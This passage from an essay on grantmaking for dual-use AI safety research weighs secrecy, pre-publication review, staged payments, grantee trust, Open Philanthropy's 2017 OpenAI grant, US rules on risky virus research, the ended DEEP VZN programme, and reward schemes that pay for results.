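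Secrecy fails most obviously when a document leaks. In the example, the private document does more harm than good once the chance that a company uses it exceeds 20%. The people who could do most with a safety finding often work at AI companies, so sharing it with them increases both the benefit and the risk. When one researcher asked how private sharing could work across several organizations, a supporter of the idea had no better answer than to keep results within one research group.

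### Reviewing results before publication

A foundation often cannot know in advance what a team will find, so it can require the team to show drafts to a reviewer, who may approve them, ask for a delay or remove details. For example, the reviewer could let the team publish evidence that its probe works but not its explanation of how models learn.

Delaying publication for a review can hurt the researchers. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, cite evidence that structural biologists who narrowly lose a race to publish have worse careers. They also cite a finding that projects with more potential attract more competition, finish faster and are of lower quality. A team that expects a three-month review may therefore rush its work to make up the time. Many universities also refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication.

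Reviewers may be too strict, because people will blame them for a harmful paper they approved but seldom hear about a useful one they blocked. A foundation can reduce this bias by asking reviewers to estimate the harm a delay would cause as well as the harm it would prevent. Even a good review of a finished paper comes late, since the team already knows the result and may talk about it. Reviewing the project before work starts avoids that problem, but the reviewer then has to judge a finding that does not exist yet.

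### Paying in stages

Paying a grant in stages lets a foundation use early results to decide whether to continue. Suppose the team's first $400,000 would do 6 units of good, and the last $200,000 is equally likely to do 8 units of good or 12 units of harm, which averages to 2 units of harm. Paying everything at the start would then do 6 − 2 = 4 units of good on average.

If the first stage reveals whether the second would do harm, the foundation can pay for the second only when it is safe. The grant is then worth 6 + 0.5 × 8 = +10. If the first stage gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the grant is worth 6 + 0.4 × 8 − 0.1 × 12 = +8. In both cases, the last $200,000 does more good than harm on average, which it would not do if the foundation had no right to stop.

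Carnehl and colleagues conclude that staged grants and intermediate reviews can help keep researchers working towards the funder's goals. But a funder who ends grants too readily can discourage ambitious work. In one model they describe, researchers choose a risky project over a safe one only if the funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. Staff may also leave while waiting for the next payment.

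In these models, the funder stops paying when a project achieves too little. A funder of dual-use safety research may instead need to stop because a project's results are too useful to AI companies. A team that would lose $200,000 by reporting such results has a reason not to look for them. The foundation can weaken this incentive by promising the same money for safer work if the team reports a problem.

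The timing of the foundation's checks on the team also matters. In a model by Carnehl and colleagues, inspections at regular intervals work best if effort makes success more likely, but random inspections work best if effort prevents a breakdown. A foundation could therefore schedule its reviews of progress and make surprise checks on whether the team keeps a dangerous test isolated from the internet.

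### Choosing a grantee who will keep the terms

No contract can cover every discovery, so a funder also has to choose people it can trust. The threat of withholding future grants helps, but it works better on some researchers than on others. In a model by Maurer and Scotchmer that Carnehl and colleagues explain, researchers do the work they promised if:

λ ≥ r × κ ÷ (v − κ)

Here λ is the chance in each period that the researchers will have another idea worth funding, r is the rate at which they discount the future, v is what a grant is worth to them, and κ is what the promised work costs them.

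The same reasoning applies roughly to a promise of secrecy, if κ includes what the researchers give up by keeping a finding private. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.1 and v is 10. If κ is 4, the researchers keep their promise when λ is at least 7%. If κ is 8, λ must be at least 40%, and if κ is 9.5, it would have to be 190%, which is impossible. The threat is therefore weakest when a finding is worth most to a company, which is when the foundation most needs the researchers to keep it private.

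The model also assumes that the funder notices when researchers break a promise and that those researchers can't get funding elsewhere. Each new donor to AI safety weakens the second assumption, unless donors tell one another who broke an agreement.

A funder who relies on trust will tend to choose people it already knows, and will miss capable people it hasn't met. Looking for trustworthy people outside the field is also expensive. Carnehl and colleagues cite evidence that scientists mostly apply for targeted grants close to their earlier work, so a funder has to offer more money to attract the same number of applications. A trustworthy grantee can still take a job at an AI company later, bringing everything they learned while working on the grant.

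The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who doubted that any action was very likely to do good thought this sort of career decision had mattered more than research papers. When asked about the worst capabilities externalities of the previous decade, the grantmaker mostly had in mind events such as the founding of DeepMind by people concerned about safety, which limits on publication would not have prevented.

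### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The best-known attempt to buy influence with a safety grant is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that the grant came with a board seat "for a few years". Much of the grant's purpose was to let the foundation help govern OpenAI at a crucial early time. Open Philanthropy later estimated that between 35% and 90% of the grant supported AI governance.

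The seat let the foundation influence the board's decisions but not veto them. In early 2018 OpenAI named Karnofsky as a member of a board that also included three OpenAI co-founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that by taking the seat, Open Philanthropy vouched for OpenAI as a safety project, and that this endorsement was more valuable to OpenAI than the cash. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, so other groups could see that it favoured OpenAI.

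Later critics also argued that the money sped up OpenAI's research. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so the grant equalled roughly a year of its spending. The critics added that Open Philanthropy's support encouraged people who cared about safety to take jobs at OpenAI, including jobs building more capable models. A defender of the grant thought this was its main downside, and guessed that such people had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. But the defender also thought that most of them would have worked there without the grant.

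The grant's supporters reply that OpenAI could have found most of the money elsewhere. One participant in a forum discussion, who had gone over the history with Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company sooner. Another commenter argued that making the AI race 0.001% faster would be a very good trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on safety, though nobody had measured either effect. A sceptic replied that a 0.1% speed-up might outweigh the same gain, but admitted to being very uncertain.

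In the podcast, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world, because he thought another company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks.

The influence did not last. Karnofsky later left the board because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Some critics concluded that the grant had achieved very little. One defender answered that traders on prediction markets had seen a real chance that Altman's removal would last, so the failure was not obvious in advance.

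Outsiders cannot settle the argument, partly because people who know what Karnofsky achieved on the board say they cannot share the details for legal reasons. But the terms had a clear weakness, because the seat was for only a few years and the foundation feared danger from much more powerful models later on. A longer commitment or a veto would have suited that danger better. OpenAI might well have rejected such terms, since the participant who had spoken to Karnofsky recalled that Altman would have been relaxed about the foundation saying no.

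State officials had more leverage over OpenAI than a foundation did, because OpenAI needed their permission but could have replaced a foundation's money. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI become a public benefit corporation. The most important requires its directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security.

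### US rules on dangerous virus research

Governments have put conditions on research into dangerous viruses for much longer. Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses may evolve and to prepare vaccines, but an altered virus could escape from a laboratory.

In October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. The pause did not cover tests on natural viruses unless scientists could expect the tests to have that effect. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The government asked researchers who already had funding to stop such work voluntarily.

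The government expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy within nine months, but took more than three years. Under the rules it adopted in December 2017, agencies referred risky proposals to a review group at the Department of Health and Human Services. The group examined only a handful of projects over the following years. Perhaps few projects met the definition, or the agencies that wanted to fund the work seldom referred it.

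In 2024 the government issued a broader policy covering both dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump required a replacement and told agencies to suspend or review research that might be dangerous. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, agencies paused 40 projects in 2025. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

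The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It states that some research is too dangerous to do "in any circumstance". Huxiu reports that the policy bans federal money for seven kinds of work, including helping pathogens evade immunity, reviving extinct pathogens and researching "mirror life" (microbes whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones). Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funds and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

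Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules used a limited list of pathogens to determine which research to examine, while the government now considers the research's possible consequences. A government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban and advise the agencies. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the government planned to implement the policy in mid-November 2026.

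Even some scientists who want strict regulation are unhappy with this rule. Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks it could be too lax or too strict, because nobody knows how officials will apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, sees it as an attempt to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

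These objections matter to AI funders because a list of forbidden experiments, though easy to follow, leaves out dangers that nobody thought to list. A rule based on consequences covers new dangers, but researchers cannot always tell in advance whether they are breaking it. For example, an interpretability team told only not to advance capabilities might not know beforehand whether its work would do so. A promise not to publish training code would be much clearer, though the team could still describe its method in words.

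### The end of DEEP VZN

In October 2021, the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million project to look for unknown animal viruses that might infect people. PATH's *USAID announces new five-year project to detect unknown viruses with pandemic potential* describes a plan to work in up to twelve countries on three families of viruses, including coronaviruses.

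That December, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID to close the programme because they feared it could accidentally start a pandemic, as the BMJ Group revealed in 2023. USAID promised a review, and in July 2023 it told Senate staff that it was ending the programme, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Senator James Risch said in a statement collected by Vote Smart that he had held up all funding because USAID lacked the controls to keep dangerous viruses safe.

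DEEP VZN shows the value of keeping the right to stop a project. When it ended, it had received about 10% of its promised money and had no permission to begin field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. USAID had therefore spent at most about $12.5 million, and the project had not collected the viruses that worried its critics. If USAID had waited until the teams had found and described a dangerous virus, stopping would still have saved money, but people would already have known about the virus.

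However, the warnings in this case came from officials outside USAID, and it took about 19 months to act on them. A foundation that relies on its own programme staff to use such a right against a grant they chose may be just as slow.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Rules that are hard to apply to virus research would be even harder to apply to interpretability research. An experiment can show whether a virus spreads more easily between mammals, but no similar test can show whether an explanation of how models learn will help a company, because that depends on what the company already knows and how it trains its models.

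In virus research, a virus can escape before researchers publish anything, so a funder has to control the laboratory work itself. Most interpretability research is harmless until someone uses the result, so limits on publication are more useful there. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities are closer to virus research because they can cause damage while they are running.

A funding ban is also a stronger tool in virology than in AI, because the US government pays for much virology research. AI companies can pay for capabilities research themselves, so a foundation that refuses a grant may only delay a finding. The government has this problem too, because its ban does not cover privately funded research, but CIDRAP reports that officials will look into ways to manage the risks of that research.

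The policy is less strict about AI than about viruses. It sets up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not ban funding for it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### Learning from past grants

Funders could write better conditions if they knew which earlier grants had done harm. The Long-Term Future Fund had kept poor track of such grants and was working on this in 2023, but it does not appear to have published a list of them since.

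A useful review has to start when the foundation makes the grant. Reviewers could write down how they think the project might do harm and what they would expect to see within two years if it did. For the three-person team, the signs might include a company citing the team's explanation of how models learn, or a member leaving to train models. Without this record, people will judge the decision by how things turned out, and reviewers will misremember how worried they were.

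The foundation should also follow the projects it refused, to see how soon another team publishes the same findings. It would learn more about counterfactual effects from a few dozen such cases than from successful applicants alone.

People also have to be willing to admit mistakes. In an argument over the OpenAI grant, one participant recommended the "blameless" reviews that software engineers hold after a breakdown, where they look for faulty procedures without punishing anyone. Another replied that such reviews work inside an organization where managers can demand answers, but nobody can demand them from a private foundation. A foundation could partly meet this objection by hiring outsiders to do the review and promising in advance to publish it.

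### Paying for results

A funder can avoid predicting a project's effects by paying only once they are visible. Until then, investors or the researchers cover the costs in the hope of a reward. This works well if the worst a project can do is fail. But if it can do harm and nobody has to pay for the damage, the prospect of a reward encourages reckless projects.

Suppose a team can choose between two projects. The safe one will certainly do 30 units of good. The risky one has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 60% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is −20. The table shows the team's average income from each if the funder pays one unit of money for each unit of good (all figures are illustrative).

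| Payment rule | Safe project | Risky project | Team prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for good results only | 30 | 40 | Risky |
| Also charge in full for harm | 30 | −20 | Safe |
| Keep a deposit of 10 if the project does harm | 30 | 34 | Risky |
| Pay no more than the project was worth in expectation at the start | 30 | 0 | Safe |

Charging research teams for the full harm they cause would solve the problem, but no team could pay for a catastrophe, and the worst ones might leave nobody to collect the payment. In this example, a deposit would help only if it exceeded about 17 units, which would exclude teams without rich backers.

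The last rule in the table needs no deposit. The funder estimates what a sensible observer would have expected when the project began, and refuses to reward a lucky gamble. The funder had hoped to avoid this kind of estimate, and hindsight may make a successful gamble look more sensible than it was. It is safer to reward only projects that the funder approved before they started. The funder must still judge the risk in advance, but it can wait for the results before deciding how much to pay.

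Ordinary grants create a milder form of the same incentive. A team whose project succeeds can expect another grant, but a team whose finding helped a company train a stronger model may get one too, because no one connected the model to the finding. A foundation that keeps no record of harm therefore already rewards teams for good results without penalizing them for harm.
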